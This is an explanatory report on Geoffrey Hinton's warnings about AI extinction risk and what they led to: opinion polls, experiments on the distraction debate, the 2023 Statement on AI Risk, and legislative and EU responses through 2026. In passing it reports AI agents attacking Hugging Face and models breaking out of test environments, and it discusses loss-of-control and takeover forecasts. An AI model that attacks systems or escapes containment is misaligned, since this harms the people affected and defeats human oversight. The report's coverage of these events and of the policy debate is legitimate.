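| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 1 May | The New York Times reports that Hinton has left Google |
| 4 May | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| 16 May | Sam Altman testifies before a Senate subcommittee |
| 30 May | Hundreds of researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement on extinction |

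Millions of people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time that spring. A change in opinion between winter and summer could have come from any or all of these.

### Public opinion

Americans became more worried about AI in 2023. The Pew Research Center asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Other pollsters asked about humanity's survival more directly, but each used a different question.

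| Pollster | When | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | December 2022 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% |
| Monmouth University | January 2023 | Worried that AI could one day threaten the human race's existence | 55% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 9–15 May 2023 | AI threatens the future of humanity | 61% |
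| Pew | August 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% |

The differences between the three middle rows probably reflect how the questions were worded, rather than the pause letter reassuring people and Hinton then frightening them. Monmouth asked about something AI *could one day* do and YouGov about something it *will* do, and people agree more readily with the first. The Reuters/Ipsos statement was easier to agree with than either, because something can threaten humanity's future without ending it. Monmouth's result still shows that over half of Americans were already worried about extinction before GPT-4, the pause letter or Hinton's departure, up from 44% in 2015.

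Only Pew asked the same question before and after Hinton's announcement. The 14-point rise it found is too large to be chance, but every event in the first table happened between its polls. A pollster could have isolated Hinton's effect only by asking one question in the last days of April and repeating it within days of the Times article, before Harris met the chief executives.

Pew's later surveys make it harder to credit Hinton with much of the rise in concern. Concern rose sharply when chatbots were new and then stopped rising. Pew's figure was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025, although Hinton won a Nobel Prize between the two surveys and gave dozens of interviews. But the question covers jobs, privacy and much else, so people could have grown more worried about a takeover and less worried about something else without changing the figure.

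Experiments can separate causes that occur together in real life, because researchers decide who sees what. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups.

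Participants who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An average rise of 0.28 would result if 28 in every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest did not move. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was about 0.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after a correction.

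Alarming headlines can change opinion a little, at least for the length of a questionnaire, but the researchers did not test whether the effect lasted. The participants came from a paid online panel, balanced for politics and gender. The headlines weren't about Hinton's resignation. A warning from a famous scientist who has just quit his job might persuade people more than an ordinary headline does, though its effect might wear off just as fast.

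Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on existential risk have not turned worry into sustained public mobilization. They think people avoid thinking about their own deaths, misjudge exponential growth, and see no connection between talk of extinction and their own lives. Their tests of campaign messages on 1,063 people supported the idea that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for campaigning and policy organizations, so they have an interest in learning which messages work but no obvious reason to prefer this answer. If they are right, Hinton chose the subject that is hardest to organize people around.

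### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

From the first week, critics thought the attention Hinton got was itself a problem. In the Associated Press report, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, responded to the wave of warnings by asking whose needs came first in the discussion of risks. She said the harms AI was already causing fell unevenly and deepened existing inequality. In June 2023, Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

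*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the complaint to poorer countries. It argues that wealthy people in the global North decide which risk matters most, and that their fear of extinction draws even more investment into the digital economy at the expense of people who are already suffering. It cites Kenya, where misinformation was a serious problem before large language models existed.

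*Big bang, low bar* replies to Nature's editors with the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Nobody has shown that an AI takeover is unlikely enough. That is a good answer to anyone who wants to drop the subject altogether, but Myers West was talking about priorities, and people can take the risk of a takeover seriously while still giving too little attention to other problems.

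*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction argument into two steps, both of which must hold. The first is that talk of existential risk has some effect, such as more hype and investment, and the second is that this effect draws attention or effort away from present harms. The first step may reverse the order of events, since ChatGPT could have caused the investment, and the investment could have caused the fear. The dates in Hinton's case fit this reading, because Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, more than three months before he left Google. The second step does not necessarily follow, since companies have worried publicly about immediate harms that could damage their brands. The paper acknowledges that executives who oppose regulation while calling for self-regulation could distract from present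 harms.

Hoes and Gilardi tested one version of the argument, that concern about extinction displaces concern about bias or lost jobs. If it does, people who have just read about extinction should rate those immediate harms as less serious than the control group does. The table gives the differences they found.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after reading about extinction | Significant after correction? |
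|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Just missed |
| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | No |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | No |

The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 predictions in advance. At the usual one-in-twenty threshold, three or four of that many tests would succeed by luck. Only one of the six results in the table is a clear effect. Readers of the extinction headlines became slightly *more* worried about immediate harms, which goes against the distraction argument. The one large fall, in the second experiment, came very close to significance but did not recur in the third, which had more participants. All groups thought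 AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The paper's title is a little firmer than these numbers support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi fairly summarize their findings as no *consistent* evidence of distraction. Hoes was more cautious still in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

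The experiments did not test the kind of distraction that critics care about most. Readers can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited space and Senate hearings have limited time. The control group read nothing, while in practice an article about extinction may take the place of one about biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, reaches much the same conclusion. It argues that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to public agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

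### Other researchers

Hinton's resignation can't have been what first alarmed Yoshua Bengio, who had already signed the pause letter in March. Bengio came round to nearly the same forecast as Hinton within months, and the two may still have influenced each other privately.

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% in 2022 and still 5% in late 2023, after GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure. Researchers had shortened their forecasts for human-level AI in the meantime, so they had evidently changed their minds about the pace of progress, which they could see for themselves, but not about the danger, which was the subject of Hinton's warning. Individual estimates can rise and fall without changing the median, so some researchers may well have listened to him.

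He may have had more effect on what researchers were willing to say in public. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Over a hundred professors of AI signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton's name came first and Bengio's second. An accompanying text explained that people still found it difficult to speak up about the most extreme risks, and that the signatories hoped to make it easier.

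Hinton had just publicly warned about AI, which may have made signing a statement about it less embarrassing for cautious professors. But David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, was the one who proposed a one-sentence statement, because more people would agree to it than to a long letter. Many signatories had warned about AI for years, and the executives who signed had commercial reasons to be seen as responsible. The pause letter had also collected thousands of signatures without Hinton's.

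The statement drew the same criticism as Hinton's interviews. Timnit Gebru objected that some of those raising the alarm had invested billions of dollars in the companies. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, replied that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were also important and urgent, and that societies can manage several risks at once. Yann LeCun and Pedro Domingos, who openly disagreed with Hinton, gave no sign that his departure from Google had persuaded them.

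### Governments in 2023 and 2024

Politicians took up existential risk quickly. *Big bang, low bar* lists the places where the question came up in 2023, including the White House, 10 Downing Street and the president's lectern in the European Parliament. It is harder to trace any of this to Hinton's resignation. Harris met the chief executives three days after the Times article, too soon for such a meeting to have been a response to it.

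Hinton was not a witness at the Senate hearing on 16 May. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists the witnesses as Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus. The hearing opened with a computer clone of Senator Richard Blumenthal's voice reading remarks ChatGPT had written about personal data, disinformation and inequality. When Blumenthal later brought up superhuman machine intelligence as a threat to humanity's existence, he was quoting something Altman had written years before.

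The influence of the Statement on AI Risk is easier to trace. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement aloud to the European Parliament that September. In November Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Hinton had some part in this as one of the statement's hundreds of signatories, but the heads of the AI companies probably had at least as much influence on Sunak, who had met several of them the week before he shared the statement.

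British politicians did not all agree. In early 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. The committee thought catastrophic risks less likely but did not rule them out, and noted that no indicators would give early warning of them.

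Hinton told the BBC in May 2024 that people in Downing Street had asked for his advice. He said he had recommended a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because AI would take so many jobs. The government did not adopt one.

The clearest test of Hinton's influence on a particular law came in California, where in August 2024 he, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to the state's leaders in support of SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models.

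### The Nobel Prize

Nine days after the veto, Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. That day, he told the Nobel organization's interviewer he hoped the prize would make him more credible when he said that AI models understood what they were saying. In his short speech at the Stockholm banquet that December, he warned that people had no idea whether they could stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves.

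Hinton's Nobel Prize in Physics added no evidence for his forecast, since it rewarded work he had done in the 1980s and physicists have no special knowledge of when AI will overtake people. But it did change how others described him. The prize is a formal credential that a senator can cite in an invitation, unlike "Godfather of AI", a nickname the press made up. HuffPost Greece notes that the international press now regularly refers to him as a laureate.

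In a documentary about him and Demis Hassabis, Hinton says that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it fully for the cause, according to Știrile ProTV. The Hungarian site 444 reports that he told the Guardian before the film was shown that he was not a "doomer", though he also said that humanity might turn out to have been better off without AI. In News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, he placed himself between deniers who put the chance of extinction at zero and prophets of doom who put it at 99%. He called people like himself, who see a significant chance, "reasonable".

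Some of Hinton's public role did not depend on his Nobel Prize. He co-founded the Hinton Lectures with the Global Risk Institute, which is funded largely by banks, insurers and pension funds. The first took place about three weeks after the Nobel announcement, so the planning must have started earlier. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ Return* (2025) describes their aim as demystifying AI for the public. Hinton sits on the committee that chooses the speaker, and in 2025 it chose Owain Evans, who studies how AI models come to behave in ways their makers did not intend.

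He has also come to call for stronger measures. In 2023 he considered a pause "completely unrealistic". In October 2025 he signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the pause letter, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. By September 2026 he was telling reporters that "we need to slow down."

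### Congress in September 2026

He said this outside a private briefing for members of Congress. Curi (2026) first reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, had organized it to discuss what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July.

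The briefing took place on 16 September. HuffPost Greece reports that it was not a hearing, so nobody testified under oath or kept minutes, and public knowledge of it comes from what participants told journalists afterwards. Asked how long Congress had to put safeguards in place, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He based this on the claim that AI was now designing better AI.

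A deadline for legislation is different from a forecast of when AI will overtake people, and the two can be consistent because a law takes time to pass and more time to work. But the deadline is nearly impossible to check. If Congress does nothing by the end of 2027 and no disaster has happened, Hinton can still say that it is too late to prevent one.

In Washington he called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl". By early November he was comparing it to the much less serious accident at Three Mile Island and saying that AI's Chernobyl was still to come.

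The fullest account of the politicians' reactions is the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026). Sanders had invited both parties, but nearly everyone who came was a Democrat. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts said afterwards that these were the last few minutes in which people could get meaningful control over AI agents. The only Republican present, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior species that endangers humanity must be taken seriously. This is the principle of *Big bang, low bar*. Kennedy added that he did not think Congress was ready to attempt a global solution.

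Kennedy was right about Congress, at least that autumn. He asked the Senate to fast-track a bill to keep AI agents from escaping human control. Fast-tracking needed every senator's consent, and Rand Paul of Kentucky refused. A separate "kill switch" bill, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their most capable models and would let the government order a shutdown. Lieu hoped for a vote before the end of the year. Leading senators of both parties had also resumed discussing older proposals, but Ted Cruz, who chaired the responsible committee, said it was still unclear whether they could agree.

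SBS attributes this renewed interest to the Hugging Face attack, not to Hinton, and the sequence of events supports that. Lieu and Moran wrote their bill in response to the attack. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that by 4 September, twelve days before the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their own bill to ban superintelligence. Hinton gave legislators who were already worried a distinguished witness, but an empty row of Republican seats suggests that he reached few others.

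### The scientists' letter, Toronto and Dublin

On 13 October, Constantin reports, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack other systems and to record every containment failure. The proposal was narrower than a pause. Because models had already broken out of their test environments, a government could adopt it without deciding when superintelligence will arrive or how dangerous it will be.

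Hinton also supports a more ambitious proposal backed by Finland's president and 32 other countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Portfolio reports that it would require testing and independent evaluation of the most advanced models and create common standards between governments. President Trump rejects international regulation, citing competition with China, and prefers to let companies regulate themselves. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, so the proposal would not cover much of the field without US participation.

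Hinton now also has influence because he draws attention to other people's forecasts, as Paul Christiano's appearance at the Hinton Lectures in November showed. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that Christiano had told journalists the month before that there was "a real chance" of AI systems within six to 18 months that humanity could hardly defeat if they turned on it. This is probably where Hinton got the 18 months that he promised to repeat to European leaders. As worded, the forecast is about what AI could do, not what it will do. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) reports that in September Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. In Toronto he said it would be something like a coin toss if the laboratories built as fast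 as they could and nobody intervened.

Few newspapers outside Canada would have covered a lecture by Christiano alone. With Hinton's endorsement, Christiano's claim reached several continents in a week, though reports often attributed it to Hinton and left out Christiano's condition that nobody intervenes.

Two days after his remarks about Christiano, Hinton spoke to the leaders of the European Union in Dublin at the invitation of António Costa, the president of the European Council. The other guest, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, spoke first, about competitiveness. Hinton's session dealt with AI's effects on society and with safety and trust, according to Interfax-Ukraine's report of the invitation. The topics included children's rights, elections, the market power of a few companies and cybersecurity.

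According to Interfax, von der Leyen said afterwards that Hinton had urged Europe to lead the creation of a global system for governing AI. She defended the AI Act, the European law that regulates AI according to risk, recalling that critics had once said it would stifle innovation and saying that people now praised Europe for acting first. The Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, two years before Hinton left Google, when he still thought a robot takeover was very far off. His warning therefore did not prompt Europe's main achievement in AI governance.

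Costa said that public trust required clear oversight, and that Europe could use its experience with the AI Act to help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, the Greek site InfoCom reports. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that von der Leyen spoke of mobilizing about €30 billion for seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, and said Europe would need at least €500 billion for technological independence. Companies like Mensch's had the prospect of funding, while Hinton had a promise that the leaders would discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, at Alden Biesen in Belgium.
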